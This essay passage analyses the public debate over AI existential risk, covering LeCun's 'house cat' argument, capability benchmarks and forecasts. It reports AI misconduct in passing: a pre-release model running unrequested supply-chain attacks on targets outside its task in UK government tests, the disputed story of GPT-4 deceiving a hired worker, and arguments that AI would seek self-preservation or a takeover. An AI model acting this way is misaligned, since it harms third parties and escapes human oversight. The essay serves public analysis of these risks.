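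The petition acknowledges serious danger and calls for safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, where experts could work on high-risk developments. It also calls for the results of the safety research to be available to society at large, but does not explain what should happen if a result is itself dangerous to publish. Biological laboratories with strict containment limit who can receive their samples. A public facility also would not stop private companies from racing, and might give them another competitor to beat.

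Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) treated LAION's proposal as an alternative to the moratorium. The petition attracted far less support than the pause letter, and openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) shows 3,627 signatures and a status of "failed". But the idea persisted, and Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* quotes European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promising to pool European AI research in a similar way.

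In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor matched each imagined harm in the letter's questions with one that had already happened. On propaganda, they argued that disinformation is harder to distribute than to write, and that open models capable of writing it had been around for a while without any prominent campaign. They worried more about people trusting faulty output. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they pointed to artists whose work had been used without payment to train image generators, and on loss of control, to chatbots that leak private data.

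In this essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly use "sci-fi" to mean distracting. They accept that people need to think about the long-term effects of AI. Narayanan went further in a tweet that Techdirt reproduces, calling the long-term concerns "valid" but saying that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore object to the letter's priorities, and a reader could accept the whole essay and still think an AI takeover is possible.

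The essay also argues that containment cannot work because language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, the knowledge is widespread, and a 4-gigabyte model based on LLaMA could already run on a 2020 laptop. This is a strong argument against containing small models but a weaker one against the letter, which concerned only systems beyond GPT-4. Few companies could train those in 2023, so a pause might have held, at least until costs fell. AI Snake Oil instead recommends product-safety rules for each application. Such rules suit a company that sells a medical chatbot, but a criminal who downloads a model and sells nothing would have no reason to follow them.

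### Against the extinction statement

Ng was humbler about the May statement than he had been about the March letter. In *Existential Risk?* (Ng 2023), he admitted that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". But because he respected Hinton and Bengio, he felt an ethical duty to make sure he understood them, and he promised to consult people who saw how AI could cause extinction. He gave his conclusion in the Halloween letter that October.

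Ng also endorsed an argument from Andreessen's June 2023 essay that every new technology sets off a moral panic. People once feared that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies. Past false alarms are a reason to be slow to believe the next one, but a weaker reason when the people who built the technology raise the alarm. Ng noticed this difference himself, remarking that prominent scientists supported the new wave of fear.

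In June 2023, LeCun told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*. At a Meta press event in Paris on 13 June, he dismissed as "preposterous" the scenario in which people accidentally build a superintelligent system that escapes before they realise what has happened. He said people "are not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems that nobody has thoroughly tested in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). This is a prediction about companies as well as machines, and the agent break-ins of 2026 would cast doubt on it.

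Yann LeCun suggested to reporters that Hinton and Bengio suffered from a failure of imagination. He said that asking about AI safety in 2023 was like asking about turbojet safety in 1930, before anyone had invented the turbojet. Careful engineering later made turbojets extremely reliable. But the British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930, so some people could already have discussed the question. A larger problem is that engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, and if the first AI failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it. LeCun answers that engineers will start with weak systems and find the faults there. That plan is reasonable if weak systems have the same faults as strong ones, and much of the disagreement is about whether they do.

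Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, raised a different objection with MIT Technology Review that month. She said that once someone treats one outcome as infinitely bad, they can no longer discuss other outcomes rationally. She is right that infinite harm distorts the comparison. Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its harm, so if the harm is infinite, any probability above zero, even one in a trillion, outweighs every ordinary concern. But the case for worry does not depend on infinite harm. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, a finite number that people can compare with other dangers. Pineau's objection works against people who refuse to estimate the probability of catastrophe, but it does not show that the probability is small.

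Lazar, Howard and Narayanan published their reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), on the same day as the extinction statement. They granted that recent progress might have raised the chance that a future system goes rogue and wipes out humanity, but denied that preventing this was a global priority. They argued that if the signatories believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories believed that such dangerous systems were still a major scientific advance away, the three argued, inequality and abuse of power by governments and companies were more urgent.

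The first half is uncomfortable for Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who kept building. They could say that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful rivals, though that belief also suits their interests. The second half is easier to answer, because protection can take longer to build than the danger takes to arrive. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the statement, made this point in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He noted that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and he wanted institutions in place before AI caught people off guard too. He also said that governments needed to deal with misinformation and malicious use at the same time.

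Lazar and colleagues also argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would be a threat much earlier than a rogue AI. This is plausible, and it is a problem for Howard, who founded the teaching and research group fast.ai and strongly supports open models. If malicious people are the nearer danger, giving them powerful models needs more justification.

### The Munk Debate

The two camps debated before an audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. The news site The Hub published interviews, recorded by its director before the debate, in which all four set out their cases.

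Bengio began with misuse, arguing that once AI smarter than people is easily accessible, someone malicious or misguided will almost certainly give it instructions that lead to a major catastrophe. He added that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to preserve itself and control its surroundings. Tegmark listed three routes to disaster: an AI that pursues a goal at odds with human ones, a person who orders an obedient AI to kill, and competition. He thought people discussed competition too little. Companies with human chief executives would lose to those without, he argued, and armies and governments would face the same pressure, until humans were no longer in charge or needed.

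LeCun repeated that safety was an engineering problem. He called it science fiction to imagine that superintelligence would appear on the day somebody switched on a machine. He said that if people could not make such systems safe, they would not build them. He gave nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered spacecraft, as examples of promising technologies that people had abandoned because of the danger. Orion is an odd example for an opponent of a pause to choose, because one of the main reasons it ended was a 1963 treaty in which governments banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

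He answered Bengio's point about malicious people by saying that good people are more numerous and better funded, and would have more powerful AI. As an example, he cited social media companies, which use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. Those companies can miss some posts without causing a catastrophe, but failing to stop a single engineered pathogen could cause one.

LeCun also conceded that the language models of the day were "intrinsically unsafe", which left him close to Bengio on that point. He said they would still be unsafe if making them larger led to human-level intelligence. He was not worried because he expected them to fall short of that level and disappear within five years, by mid-2028, replaced by more controllable designs. Anyone who accepts his view of language models but not his forecast has reason to be more alarmed than he is. In late 2026 the leading commercial systems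 are still built on language models, and LeCun's own company is still working on the replacement.

Mitchell disputed one piece of evidence, a widely repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and had lied to him about why. She had looked into it and found that a person had prompted the model throughout, suggested the kind of worker to use and typed everything in, since GPT-4 had no access to the web. She said current systems are tools with no desires of their own. She considered misuse the only plausible route to extinction but did not believe in it either, because societies have many layers of protection against a sudden shock. Her correction is a good reason to distrust that story, but it is less relevant to later systems that can use the web, and Bengio did not claim that GPT-4 was dangerous by itself.

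Tegmark complained about the tone of the dismissals, saying people admitted they did not know how the systems worked but were still sure there was nothing to worry about. Bengio was more conciliatory. He did not know whether dangerous AI was three years away or 30, but thought work should start now either way, since too little had been done about climate change for decades.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI poses an existential threat and 33% opposed it. Only 3% had changed their minds by the end, according to Munk Debates (2023), although the blog Global Nerdy puts the gain for LeCun and Mitchell at 4%. They won on either figure, because the side that gains votes wins. More than 60% of the audience still supported the motion. Ticket buyers are not a representative sample of the public, and they could vote yes for different reasons, since a "threat" can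 be a likely disaster or merely a possible one.

### When the remedy is the danger

Jeremy Howard made the fullest argument against the remedy in July. Howard, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, did not deny that AI might be catastrophic. He began from uncertainty about what might become possible, and asked whether strict licensing of models would help if the worst fears were right. His argument runs roughly as follows:

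1. A general-purpose model is like a computer, in that its safety depends on what people do with it. Nobody can guarantee that the model itself is safe.
2. Rules that demand such a guarantee will therefore end up limiting who may have full access to powerful models.
3. If AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, the few companies and governments with full access will gain enormous power over everyone else.
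4. That imbalance may be impossible to undo, and could itself destroy the kind of society that the rules were meant to protect.

He feared that licensing and surveillance could roll back the gains of the Enlightenment, when knowledge and power spread beyond a small elite. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and support open models, so that all of society could study the dangers and defend itself.

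Howard's argument, unlike most of the replies, gets stronger as AI gets more dangerous, because it matters little who controls AI if it never amounts to much. Supporters of licensing need to explain who would restrain the licensed companies, and promises of good behaviour are a weak answer. The weakest part of Howard's argument is his confidence in shared defence. If attack is much easier than defence, giving everyone the same tools favours the attacker. And if nobody knows how to control a system, giving many people copies of it does not help.

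Both camps feared concentrated power. The pause letter said that decisions about powerful AI must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". During the April talk, LeCun said that Bengio distrusted companies that control a technology for profit, but that he himself did not think such control intrinsically bad. By 2024 LeCun had moved closer to Howard, and in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". In May 2026 he still thought extinction fears were wrong, as well as "extremely destructive", and said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because of them.

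Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. LeCun and Ng both signed it while they were publicly accusing large AI companies of lobbying against open models. Its tone was quite different from theirs, and it did not mention doomers or science fiction. It conceded that malicious people could abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers could deploy them badly, but said the same was true of proprietary models. It said that believing only tight proprietary control could prevent society-wide harm was naive at best and dangerous at worst. It also called openness a global priority, the phrase the extinction statement had used for reducing the risk of extinction.

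Its central claim was that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. This has often been true of ordinary software, where developers can send out repairs, but it is less clearly true of model weights that have already been released. The claim concerns how to reduce a danger that both sides accept, so evidence about released models can support or undermine it. Someone worried about catastrophe could therefore sign the statement without contradiction.

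The Mozilla Foundation kept to this approach in a later petition, *Add Your Name*, which asks for openness "with safeguards to prevent misuse". Hugging Face, Mistral and LAION are among the listed supporters of Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025). Its title no longer mentions safety, and it bases the case for open models on independence from a few large suppliers, as LAION did in March 2023.

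## The claim that AI is less capable than a house cat

LeCun often compares AI with a house cat when he argues that it is too primitive to threaten humanity. He says that a cat understands the physical world, remembers, plans and does some reasoning, and that language models do all of this worse. The comparison started as a remark about research goals and became an argument against urgent safety work. It is more useful than most of the dismissals because people can test it. Tests of physical understanding still mostly support his claim, but results on reasoning and planning shifted against it in 2025 and 2026. An AI system that attacks a computer network needs reasoning and planning more than it needs physical understanding.

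### From research goal to "complete B.S."

LeCun was comparing AI to cats before ChatGPT existed. In January 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he discussed training machines to fill in missing parts of text and video. He said it was unclear whether this would lead to human-level intelligence or "just cat level intelligence". The cat was a modest target for researchers, and the remark was not about safety.

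On 5 February 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, he posted that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before it reached the level of humans, and that "we are nowhere near that". He added that a house cat had far more common sense than any large language model (LLM), whatever the model's skill with language. *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces the text.

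A year later LeCun took the comparison to the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Gulf Today's *AI will not replace humans any time soon Chief AI Scientist* (2024) gives the title of his session as "Will AI Lead Us to Our End?" Language Log quotes the arithmetic he used there to support the comparison. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections in total. LeCun treated each connection as equivalent to one parameter in a language model. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. He concluded that a model was already about the size of a cat's brain, and that if it was still less clever than a cat, then "we are missing something conceptually big".

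Language Log objected that a connection between two brain cells is much more complicated than a parameter. If that complexity matters, GPT-4 was effectively smaller than a cat's brain, and a bigger model of the same kind might catch up. But readers of the blog pointed out that much of a cat's brain handles movement, vision and hearing, so the part that reasons must be fairly small. In that case the cat does more than GPT-4 with a smaller network, and LeCun is more likely to be right that something is missing. Nobody knows how to weigh these two corrections, so the size comparison is weak evidence for either side.

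In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led a team working on the control of very capable AI. He wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun disputed the urgency, replying that they would first need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*.

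The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat" on 11 October 2024, according to Mind Matters. When the interviewer asked whether AI might soon become powerful enough to be a hazard, LeCun called the idea "complete B.S." In *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."*, midian182 reports that he also said language models prove "you can manipulate language and not be smart". Bengio said he hoped LeCun was right, but he wanted governments involved and did not think competition between companies would protect the public.

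### The argument behind the comparison

LeCun has never set the argument out formally, but his statements fit together roughly like this:

1. Cats have a model of the physical world and a persistent memory, and they can plan and reason to some extent.
2. Language models lack these four abilities, or have them only in a primitive form.
3. An AI system would need all four to be a serious danger to humanity.
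4. More training of the present kind will not supply them, and nobody yet has a design that would.
5. So no such danger is close, and alarm about it is premature.

He has stated the first, second and fourth steps many times. He mostly leaves the third unstated, although the conclusion depends on it. *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter*, the Observer's article on the Dubai interview, omits the third step. The Observer wrote that LeCun thinks the fear of powerful models is largely imaginary because current AI has not reached even the level of a cat (repost, 2024).

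LeCun hedged the second step in the 2024 episode of Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that language models can do none of the four things "or they can only do them in a very primitive way". Developers might improve a primitive ability with the methods they already have, while a completely absent one may require a new invention.

### The data argument

LeCun's main reason for the fourth step is that text holds too little information about the world. He gave his figures in the same episode. Developers train a large model on about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) of two bytes each, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person who read for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second:

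16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 20,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By these figures, the child has received more than 50 times as much data through the eyes as the model has from text. LeCun concludes that people get most of their knowledge by observing the world and acting in it.

Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may carry far more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that language describes the world only approximately. He said that a person building something out of wood imagines the result of each action without needing words.

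Fridman's objection is strong. On LeCun's estimate, a child who stares at a ceiling for a minute receives over a gigabyte of data, yet the child learns almost nothing. Children who are born blind receive no visual data but still learn to talk, reason and find their way around, so human intelligence cannot depend on 10¹⁵ bytes of vision. They do have touch, hearing and the ability to act, which fits LeCun's broader view that minds need contact with some kind of world. A large amount of sensory data is also not enough by itself, since a four-year-old cat has spent thousands of hours looking at things and cannot read.

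By February 2025 LeCun was using a weaker version of the claim. At a summit in Paris he said that a four-year-old has seen as much data as the biggest language model, Brodsky reports in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. If the amounts are equal, the argument has to depend on the kind of data.

### Tests of physical understanding

Researchers at Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, built *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), one of the best tests of models' understanding of objects. It uses 1,416 realistic videos of about ten seconds each, made with a game engine, and half of them show something impossible. The videos test whether a viewer expects objects to continue existing when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and be solid.

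In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick obstacle is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, so a video in which it passes straight through is impossible. Without the obstacle, the ball should roll straight on. Each scene comes as a set of four videos, two possible and two impossible, so that a model cannot get the right answer from the obstacle or the ball's path alone.

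The researchers asked chatbots that accept video whether each event was plausible. For models that predict what comes next in a video, they measured the prediction error, expecting it to be larger for impossible events than for possible ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Test subject | IntPhys 2, main videos |
|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 96.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 (Meta) | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 55.6% |
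| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 53.8% |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 (Alibaba) | 52.3% |

These scores overstate the models' ability, because the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. An earlier version of V-JEPA scored 54% on the new test but 98% on an older one with simpler scenes, which had made the problem look nearly solved.

The results support LeCun's low opinion of language models but give little support to his alternative. V-JEPA 2, which uses the kind of design he recommends, beat the best chatbot by only two percentage points. Later studies add little support. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested whether the internal activity of various video models contains information about which events are possible, and found accuracies of roughly 55% to 68%. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) used a similar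 method on a large version of V-JEPA 2 and found about 58%. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports a better result for the same family of designs, since its model's prediction error rose reliably when an object suddenly jumped to another place. But the tests used three simple simulated environments, and the fall from 98% to 54% is a reason for caution about results from simple tests.

IntPhys 2 also bears on the data argument. If children learn physics mainly by watching, as LeCun said in 2022, a model might learn it from a child's view of the world. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) tests this idea with IntPhys 2, using training videos from SAYCam, a collection of recordings from cameras on young children's heads. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) describes the resulting performance as limited. The recordings cover only a small part of a childhood, so training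 on a larger collection might work better. Still, the result is some evidence that children also need to touch and move things to learn physics.

Nobody has reported a cat's score on IntPhys 2, so the nearest thing to a direct comparison with animals is Animal-AI, a simulated arena in which researchers recreate laboratory experiments on animals. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) let three language models control a ball-shaped character in this arena. The models had to collect green and yellow balls, which sometimes meant going around walls, remembering where a hidden ball was or using an object as a tool. They attempted 40 tasks at ten levels of difficulty, three times each, and the researchers compared their results with those of 59 children aged 6 to 10 who did the same tasks.

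The children clearly did better overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro managed some of the easiest tasks and scored close to zero on most of the hard ones. A worked example made no notable difference.

However, the set-up was harder for the models than for the children. The models moved by writing short scripts, such as an instruction to turn 180 degrees, and received one still image after each script ran, so a model that turned around could miss a ball it had passed halfway through the turn. The models were also limited to 30 scripts per task, while the children could react continuously. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have hidden some of the models' understanding.

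Newer models do better, though they still make mistakes that a toddler might not. In *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026), the model used still images to steer towards a toy penguin in a room. When the penguin went out of view, GPT-5.1 correctly inferred that it must be to the left. But the model then saw another soft toy in the distance on the right, mistook it for the penguin and headed towards it.

*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found GPT-5 ahead of all other models but often more than 30 percentage points behind people, on tasks such as imagining a scene from another viewpoint. On a test of spatial visualisation in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50%, compared with 36% for the best earlier model and about 79% for people. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so the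 gap may be smaller now. LeCun's claim about physical understanding was right about the models tested, but the gap has been closing without the new design he thinks is necessary.

### The object on the pushed table

LeCun also made a failed prediction about physical knowledge. In his January 2022 conversation with Fridman, he described somebody pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object moves with the table, he said, but no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful. ChatGPT, released that November, could answer the question correctly, and so could GPT-4.

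This is only one easy question, and later models may have read discussions of LeCun's example. But models still give sensible answers when people change the details, for instance by asking about a cup on a tray. The information seems to be in the text indirectly, spread over many sentences about spilled drinks, moving vans and trays, though LeCun had claimed it was not there at all.

A model that can describe what happens to an object on a pushed table may still fail to follow an object on a screen. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes a similar gap in tests of whether predictive models work out the hidden structure behind their data. The models did so in very simple cases but did worse as the number of possible states grew. In the board game Othello, they could predict legal moves but were bad at inferring the arrangement of the pieces. So correct answers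 about the pushed table refute LeCun's claim about text, but they do not prove that a model understands objects as well as a cat does.

### Reasoning, planning and memory in 2026

In the 2024 podcast LeCun compared a language model to a distracted person who answers a question automatically. The model, he said, produces one word after another without planning the answer. Since then developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and to work as agents that run code, check the result and try again. LeCun does not make an exception for these methods. The notes to *EP20*, a December 2025 podcast, quote him saying that more synthetic data, more human trainers and new forms of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) are "just never going to work" as a path to superintelligence.

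AI models can plan and complete longer tasks than they could in 2023. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

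A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so the figure does not show that it can replace a worker for two days. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with clear goals, which are tidier than most jobs. But a system that finishes two-day programming tasks even half the time must be able to plan in some useful sense.

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case for LeCun because it tests learning in unfamiliar situations. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day in September. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard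 software for comparing models, and 99.9% with software that let it use OpenAI's own features for managing its context, the material a model can refer to while it works.

The first score is the fair one for comparing models, but the gap between the two scores bears on LeCun's point about persistent memory. He complains that language models work within a fixed context and do not learn from new experiences, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. This is still largely true of the model itself, whose weights do not change while people use it. But software around the model can store notes and retrieve them when needed, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that this can make a large difference. Such notes are a clumsy substitute for a cat's memory, but an agent that keeps good ones can still carry out a long plan.

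LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that models seem to reason when they are really "regurgitating" their training data. Results on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, make this difficult to maintain. The best model solved about 5% of its hardest tier in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The score calls for some caution because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems. Even so, memory alone is unlikely to explain such a high score on problems that mathematicians wrote for the test.

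The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models in simulated computer networks. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports results for a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. Nobody had asked it to attack, and the targets were outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did the same in 6.3% of runs. Understanding solid objects as a cat does would not have helped the models carry out these attacks. The publicly released version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

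LeCun accepts part of this evidence. In March 2026 The News International quoted him saying that language models are becoming "really good at generating code" but will not lead to human-level intelligence. He could add that he would expect a machine for manipulating symbols to succeed at mathematics and programming. That would be a fair defence of his view of intelligence, but not of his view of danger, because computer networks also run on code.

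### Why a ranking against cats says little about danger

The phrase "smarter than a cat" suggests a single scale of intelligence, with bacteria near the bottom, cats somewhere in the middle and people at the top. Language Log noted that "smart" can mean many things and that cats cannot summarise the news. The table below ranks a healthy cat, an adult without specialist training and a leading AI model of late 2026 on seven tasks. The model has a computer with internet access but no robot body. The rankings are judgements, several of which draw on the test results above.

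| Task | Cat | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump from a fence to a narrow ledge | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Find a toy that has rolled out of sight | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Work out an unfamiliar computer game | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Grow a virus in a laboratory | Cannot | 1st, with help | Cannot alone |
| Solve a research-level mathematics problem | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Write 1,000 personalised fraudulent emails in an hour | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
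| Find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The cat beats the model on the first two tasks, so judged on those alone, AI has not reached the level of a cat. But those results don't show how the model does on the last two tasks, which matter much more to a bank or a hospital. A cat gets around a room better than any language model, but it can't break into a power company. Being worse than a cat at some things therefore does not make a system harmless, and the third step of LeCun's argument fails for harms that an attacker can do entirely through a computer.

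The virus task shows that the inference also fails for misuse. A model cannot handle a test tube, but the person it helps can supply hands, eyes and common sense about objects, so the marginal risk does not depend on whether the model can keep track of objects itself.

One Slashdot reader replied to LeCun that a coronavirus is "way dumber than a cat, and yet..." This is a good counterexample to the idea that only clever things are dangerous. It is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because a virus can copy itself inside human bodies without planning, while an AI system would have to obtain computers and electricity.

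LeCun's argument is stronger against the fear that AI will take over the world or kill everyone without human help. To survive without people, an AI system would have to run power stations, repair machines and make new chips. Those jobs require physical skills that current models lack. An AI could pay people to do the work, trick them into it, or use robots, but each of these would make the plan more difficult and more likely to be noticed. The lack of physical skill is therefore evidence against a takeover by today's models, at least one that leaves no humans alive. It is much weaker evidence against a takeover by later models, since they may gain those skills.

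### LeCun's bet on world models

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun still held the same view of language models at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026. He has also made the goal sound harder over time. According to the notes to *EP20*, he thinks the hardest problem in AI is reaching the level of a dog, and that getting from there to the level of a human would be easier. If he is right about that, a machine as capable as a dog would be a reason for alarm, because human-level AI might soon follow.

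His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build the missing part. The world model that he described on the 2024 podcast amounts to a function, *f*:

next state = f(current state, action)

A system with a good *f* can predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. LeCun's example is a driver beside a cliff who knows, without trying it, that turning the wheel would send her over the edge.

The hard part is learning *f* from video. A language model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do that usefully for every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, for example, no system could predict the pattern on the carpet. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts summaries of the video instead of its pixels. One part of the system makes a compact summary of the complete video and another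 of a version with pieces missing. A second part learns to predict the first summary from the second. The summaries can leave out the carpet's pattern while still including the furniture and its movement through the frame. The V-JEPA models in the IntPhys 2 tests work this way.

Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, says the company is starting with fundamental research and will not have a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. LeCun has given no date for the first model.

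LeCun's side would have a clear success if a system trained mainly on video came close to the human score of 92% on the IntPhys 2 videos whose answers Meta has withheld, and then learned a new physical skill about as fast as a person does. LeCun often mentions that teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Language-model systems of the same year would also have to remain far behind, because otherwise the new design would be only one of several that work. If language-model systems reached those scores first, LeCun would be wrong about the design.

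None of this would vindicate LeCun's claim that alarm is premature. That claim requires language-model agents to stop improving at long programming tasks and network attacks before they can do serious damage, and to make no further progress until somebody supplies a world model. The results of 2026 suggest otherwise. If AMI Labs succeeds, LeCun will also no longer be able to use the cat comparison as a reason for calm, because he will have built what he told Leike nobody knew how to design. He would then have to rely on his other claim, that people will be able to control it.

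## The claim that dangerous AI is too far off to plan for

LeCun and Ng also argue that even if AI could one day become dangerous, it is too early to plan for that. They give three reasons, which they often run together: the danger is decades or centuries away, nobody can make a machine safe before someone has designed it, and progress will be gradual enough for people to notice and correct problems. One reason can fail while another holds. A person can expect human-level AI in 2030 and still think that safety work has to wait for a design, or expect it in 2130 and still fear that it will arrive in a sudden jump.

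### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Ng made his comparison in early 2015, when Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning about AI. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people might settle Mars in a few hundred years, and overpopulation might then kill many of them, but nobody could do anything useful about it now. Evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, which was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". In a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that people had not landed on Mars yet. He was still using the comparison two years later, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

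Ng claims both that the problem is remote and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. The second claim does not follow from the first, and his example makes it look more obvious than it is. A commenter in the 2015 forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") pointed out that Ng had picked a case where early work is plainly useless. The example does not show that early work on AI is useless too, which was the point in dispute.

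In the late 1950s, scientists were already worried about another Mars problem, contamination by microbes carried on spacecraft, years before any spacecraft got there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and NASA baked its Viking landers in an oven before launching them in 1975. Settlers could respond to overpopulation as it slowly built up, but nobody could remove microbes that had spread across a planet. How early to start planning for a problem depends on whether it can be reversed as well as on how far off it is.

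### What forecasters expected in 2026

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they predict different things. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when AI will take over the work of AI companies. One of its milestones, the Automated Coder, is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Another, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is an AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

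Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, collects forecasts on two AI milestones. "Weakly general" AI must, among other things, do well in a school mathematics exam, learn an old video game and pass a modest Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. "General" AI must pass a much harder Turing test and assemble a model car. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that asked AI experts and people with a strong record of prediction about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

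| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (one author's median) |
| AI Futures, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | General AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than top professionals | 2047, if before 2100 |
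| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than top professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

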